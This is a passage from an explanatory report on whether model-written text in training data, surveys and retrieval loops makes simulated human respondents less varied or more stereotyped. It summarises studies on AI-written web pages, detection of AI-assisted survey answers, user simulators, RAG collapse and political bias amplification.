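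All this is strong evidence against general degradation, but little evidence about whether models keep the variety found among people. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, which can't show whether a model has forgotten some of the opinions people hold about, for example, abortion. The losses were also measured on base models, before any post-training narrows their output.

Even on text about politics, average loss would barely rise if a model stopped expressing a minority opinion. Suppose 1 percent of people give some answer, and a model's probability for it falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The average loss on that question rises by only 0.014, because the model does slightly better on the other 99 percent of answers. OpenAI's loss recently fell by about eleven times that amount in a year, and the effect on ordinary text would be even smaller, because only a small share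 of its tokens expresses an opinion. A model could therefore become ten times less likely to express rare opinions while its average loss kept falling to new lows.

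## Whether training on model output makes the imitation of people worse

Rare opinions can disappear even as average loss falls, so the claim that simulated people grow more uniform with each generation of models needs direct evidence. There is good evidence that model-written text is getting into training data and some evidence that models pick up each other's habits, but almost no evidence about how this affects simulated respondents.

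### How much of the web models have written

Many developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of public web pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used a detector from the company Pangram to check 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of the pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT, the figure was 35 percent.

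The detector scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and Pew Research Center counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so the 10 percent includes pages that a person wrote and a model then edited. The detector also flagged about 1 percent of the pages from 2021 and 2022, most of which must be false alarms. The 35 percent is less reliable because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. That leaves at most about 1,500 dated pages in the July sample, and they aren't a random selection. However, a study by Dolezal and colleagues that used a different archive also found 35 percent for new websites.

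Kovač and colleagues' experiment with recursive training on tweets gives a rough idea of whether 10 percent is enough to do harm. When a sixteenth of the newly added text was synthetic, quality and variety barely changed over 20 generations. They fell more at an eighth and further at a quarter, and the losses stopped growing at about a half. By that measure, the web as a whole is near the point where losses begin, and recently written pages are well past it. But those models were small and trained on only 4,000 posts per generation. Developers also discard much of what they crawl and add synthetic text of their own, so the synthetic share of their training data isn't the same as the web's.

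The effect also depends on which pages are synthetic. In early 2026, the detector flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. Common Crawl misses pages behind a login, which probably includes many of the places where people argue about politics. If synthetic text in one kind of source has little effect on how models write in another, as Kovač and colleagues found, many synthetic product descriptions may barely change how a model imitates an angry voter.

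### Survey answers written with AI help

Surveys contaminated with AI-written answers could do more damage than their small volume suggests, because researchers use human survey answers to train, correct and grade simulations. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind verbalized sampling). In that study, 34 percent of participants on a major crowdsourcing platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. The AI-written answers were more alike than the human ones.

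Such answers make a simulation look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example of rectification, 58 of 100 people said yes where the model had predicted 68, which lowered the estimate for the population from 70 to 60 percent. Suppose that 20 of the 100 had let the same model answer for them. The "human" figure becomes 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 68 = 60 percent. The model's apparent error then shrinks by a fifth, the same share as the answers it supplied, from 10 points to 8, and the corrected estimate is 62 percent.

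These answers are hard to remove if people use the models well. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie took three surveys from before 2020, when the answers were certainly human, and had language models polish a person's own answers, answer each question from scratch, or play one particular respondent throughout, using a portrait based on that person's answers. They then calculated the chance that a detector would rate a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best existing detector for each survey scored 0.81 to 0.93 on answers written from scratch and 0.64 to 0.74 on polished ones. On the imitated respondents, no existing detector scored above 0.68.

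The imitated respondents did give themselves away over a whole questionnaire. In a survey on mental health in the technology industry, they filled in 10 open-ended fields where people filled in 2, and in a survey of PhD students the length of their answers varied only half as much. A detector built on four such cues raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75. Set to wrongly flag 5 percent of real people, it caught 28 percent of the imitations. If 100 of 1,000 respondents are imitations, this removes 28 of them along with 45 real people, and the imitations' share falls only from 10 to 7.8 percent. (The real people it removes will probably include those who conscientiously answered everything.)

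### Assistants trained on imitated users

Developers also deliberately train models on imitated people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues tested how much the quality of the imitation matters. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, changing only the simulated user that each copy talked to. Two other models scored each conversation.

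All the simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter assistant. Some were the assistant prompted to play a user, sometimes with details to make it more realistic, such as a real person's opening message or a persona like "impatient". Another was fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, much as Naous and colleagues had done for UserLM-8b.

Then 283 people compared the assistants side by side while working on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. The study also used WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations in which other models grade the assistants' responses with checklists.

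| Simulated user in training | People preferred it to the original assistant | WildBench wins over the original | Score with the basic role-player (0 to 100) | Score with the fine-tuned user (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | | | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Basic role-player | 50.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player, real opening message | | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player, personas | | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
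| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 58.1% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

Training with the basic role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player by 20 points, but real people didn't like the result any better than the original. 57.3 percent of the time, they preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the one trained with the role-player. Training with a bigger fine-tuned user brought a significant improvement on WildBench, where the assistant beat the original 75.0 percent of the time, but training with a bigger role-player did not. This fits the finding that newer and stronger assistants aren't clearly better at playing customers.

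These results count against the claim that training on model output always does harm. All the simulated users were models. The one that improved the assistant did so because it had learned from real people's messages, and even the basic role-player left the assistant about as good as before. But the experiment covers only one round of training, and nobody tested whether the resulting assistants had become worse at imitating people.

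There are hints that models pass on particular stock answers through training data. Olmo 3.1 32B began to offer "serendipity" as a random word only after instruction tuning. Parikh found the word in 395 of 2.15 million tuning examples, but some of these involved a made-up tool for picking random words, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. DeepSeek's V3-0324, whose census answers were often identical, was trained on output from DeepSeek's reasoning model. But V3.2 also has synthetic reasoning in its training history, and its answers were among the most varied in the census. Both cases are correlations, and the DeepSeek one shows that the rest of the training can outweigh the effect of synthetic data.

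If habits spread this way, models from different companies should become more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 two sets of open-ended requests. When the models were asked for unusual uses for objects such as a shoe or a hammer, the average distance in meaning between different companies' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from "Artificial Hivemind", it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

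Parikh's one-word answers showed no such overall trend. Patel, Crossman and colleagues embedded each list of uses as a single text, so some of the convergence they found could come from newer models formatting lists in the same way. They also can't tell whether models converge because they learn from each other's output, share human training data or use the same training methods.

### Models that read their own writing

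A model's answers can narrow without retraining. Many assistants search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If someone publishes an assistant's answer, the assistant may later find it and use it as a source.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop for 1,019 questions. They work at Graphite, a marketing firm with an interest in which brands assistants mention. For each question, they collected ten answers from a model given real web pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited. They then had the model expand one or more of the answers into articles, added these to the original sources or replaced the sources with them, and had the model answer the question again.

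For questions that call for a list, such as the best Twitch streamers, Druck and Smith counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same things. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, they counted them as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged the two answers in every sampled pair to be paraphrases. By these definitions, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6 percent) ended in collapse. The table shows the percentage of questions with collapsed answers at the start and end.

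| What happened to the model's articles | Model | List questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced all sources each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replaced one source each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Replaced one source each round | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% → 92% | 11% → 98% |
| Replaced one source each round | Gemini 3 Pro | 3% → 80% | 7% → 69% |
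| Joined a pool that the software searched | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Joined a pool that the software searched | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |

When GPT-5.2 Chat's own writing replaced just one of five to ten sources, the answers to 23 percent of list questions collapsed, compared with 29 percent when it replaced every source. The models cited their own articles more often than those articles' share of the sources would predict, and Druck and Smith report that this preference remained after they controlled for quality.

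Chance partly determined which answers remained. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different sets of streamers. *Half-Life* appeared in all ten of the first answers about the best video games of all time and in none of the last. This looks more like random drift in small samples than a steady pull toward the most popular answer.

The 80 percent figure isn't a forecast. Druck and Smith added no new human pages during the simulations, and every article came from an answer to the same question the model would be asked again. All ten answers in a round drew on the same sources, whereas real users' searches bring up different pages. But assistants already draw on a lot of model-written text. Of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions, a detector flagged 39 percent of those cited in January 2026 and 43 percent of those cited in June as at least partly AI-written.

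Because the loop doesn't change the model, removing the articles should restore the variety. The loop matters for simulated people only if they can look things up. Verasight's simulated voters came close to this, as their answers shifted toward whatever a news summary implied. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when simulated respondents read articles about earlier simulated polls.

### People who write like models

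*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews findings that human writing style is also becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. On Reddit, the use of language models is associated with the loss of stylistic cues that used to reveal a writer's personality or background. College application essays written by models resemble those of affluent applicants and vary less within each group.

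The same habits appear on the web. According to Bestvater and colleagues, em dashes are about twice as frequent on recent pages as they were in 2023, and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" are nearly three times as frequent. But these counts include pages that models wrote. In much of the other evidence, too, we can't tell people who have adopted a model's style from people who pasted in its text.

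The difference hardly matters for the next model's training data, since the text is less varied either way, but it matters a good deal for judging simulations. If people start to write like assistants, a simulated user who sounds like an assistant becomes a better imitation, and the measured gap between simulated and real people could shrink even though the model hasn't changed. The evidence is mostly about style, and it doesn't show that people's opinions on abortion or taxes have converged.

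### Opinions over generations of models

No published experiment seems to have trained a series of models on one another's output and compared each model's answers with those of human respondents. The closest experiments track the political lean of generated text. In the small base models that Kovač and colleagues trained on senators' tweets, tweets at both political extremes became rarer and neutral ones more common.

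In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of every article, and the next model was trained only on those versions. They repeated this for ten generations and used a separate program to classify the articles by political lean. Of the articles written by the model trained on human text, 53.7 percent were right-leaning. That share rose to 67.6 percent by the sixth generation and then leveled off. Centrist articles stayed at roughly 35 percent, so left-leaning ones must have almost disappeared.

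The experiment probably overstates how fast this would happen. The researchers generated text deterministically, without random sampling, so the model's preferences counted for more than they would in ordinary use. The articles also gradually became incoherent, and a classifier that learned from real news can't say much about the politics of gibberish. (The shift began while the text was still readable, though.)

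It is also unclear whether keeping old data would have prevented the shift. In the October 2024 version of the paper, accumulating data reduced both the growing bias and the collapse in quality, but in the May 2025 revision, bias can keep growing even when the collapse is controlled.

The models' output drifted toward the middle in one experiment and toward the right in the other. The experiments used different starting models, human text and ways of generating text, any of which could explain the disagreement. In both, part of the political range faded. Neither experiment measures how well a model would imitate the public, since senators and news outlets aren't a sample of it.

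Work on gender is less directly relevant to this question. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) studies models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies of people in 28 professions, and *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) follows three generations of synthetic instructions from Google's Gemma 2 2B. Gender bias in generated text is related to stereotyping, but measuring it doesn't show how closely simulated women's answers match those of real women.

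The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because a suitable measure exists. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares how often two answers to the same question match in a model and among people. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they vary too little. The study fine-tuned four models on human answers to three large opinion surveys. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio was within 10 percent of 1 for every model and survey. With fewer examples, one small model got worse before it got better, and its ratio reached 2.22 on the General Social Survey.

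One could let such a model answer the survey, train the next model on its answers and calculate the ratio again. Suppose a group is split 60 to 40, so that two of its members agree 52 percent of the time. If each model learns from 60 of the previous model's answers, chance alone would raise the ratio to about 1.14 after ten generations. A larger increase would mean something other than chance was also narrowing the answers.

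### What theory predicts for each failure

The same mechanism can reduce variation and increase stereotyping. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans say yes to a question, and each new model perfectly learns the distribution of answers that the previous model gave for each party at a temperature of 0.9. After ten generations, 92 percent of simulated Democrats and 24 percent of simulated Republicans say yes. The gap between the parties has grown from 30 points to 68, although the overall share has moved only from 55 to 58 percent. But if 90 and 70 percent had said yes at the start, the shares would reach 99.8 and 92 percent, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 8. So repeated training could exaggerate party differences on some questions and shrink them on others.

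The assistant's manner could spread more simply, through web text. As assistants write more of the web, a base model that predicts the web accurately will write like an assistant more often. Fortier and colleagues suspected that this had happened to Qwen3 but didn't test it. A base model can also learn where assistant-style text belongs, and training on real users' messages seems to remove much of the assistant's manner.

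The theory gives no clear prediction about brittleness, because it describes how the spread of answers changes, not how a model reacts to a reworded question. Less varied training text might leave a model less prepared for unusual wordings. But some developers have models rewrite the same page in several styles, and training on those versions might leave a model better prepared.

| Failure | Does theory predict that it gets worse? | Has anyone shown it over several generations? | In which models? |
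|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | No clear prediction | Apparently not | None |
| Low variation | Yes, if model output replaces human text or is already too uniform; much less if enough human text stays in the mix | Yes for wording and for the political range of generated text; apparently not for fit to human respondents | OPT-350M, GPT-2, SmolLM2 and base models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters |
| Stereotyping | Yes where groups' usual answers differ; where they agree, differences between groups shrink | Researchers have studied gender bias in generated text, but apparently not simulated respondents | Gemma 2 2B, among others |
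| Assistant's manner | Probably, as assistants write more of the training text | Apparently not | None |
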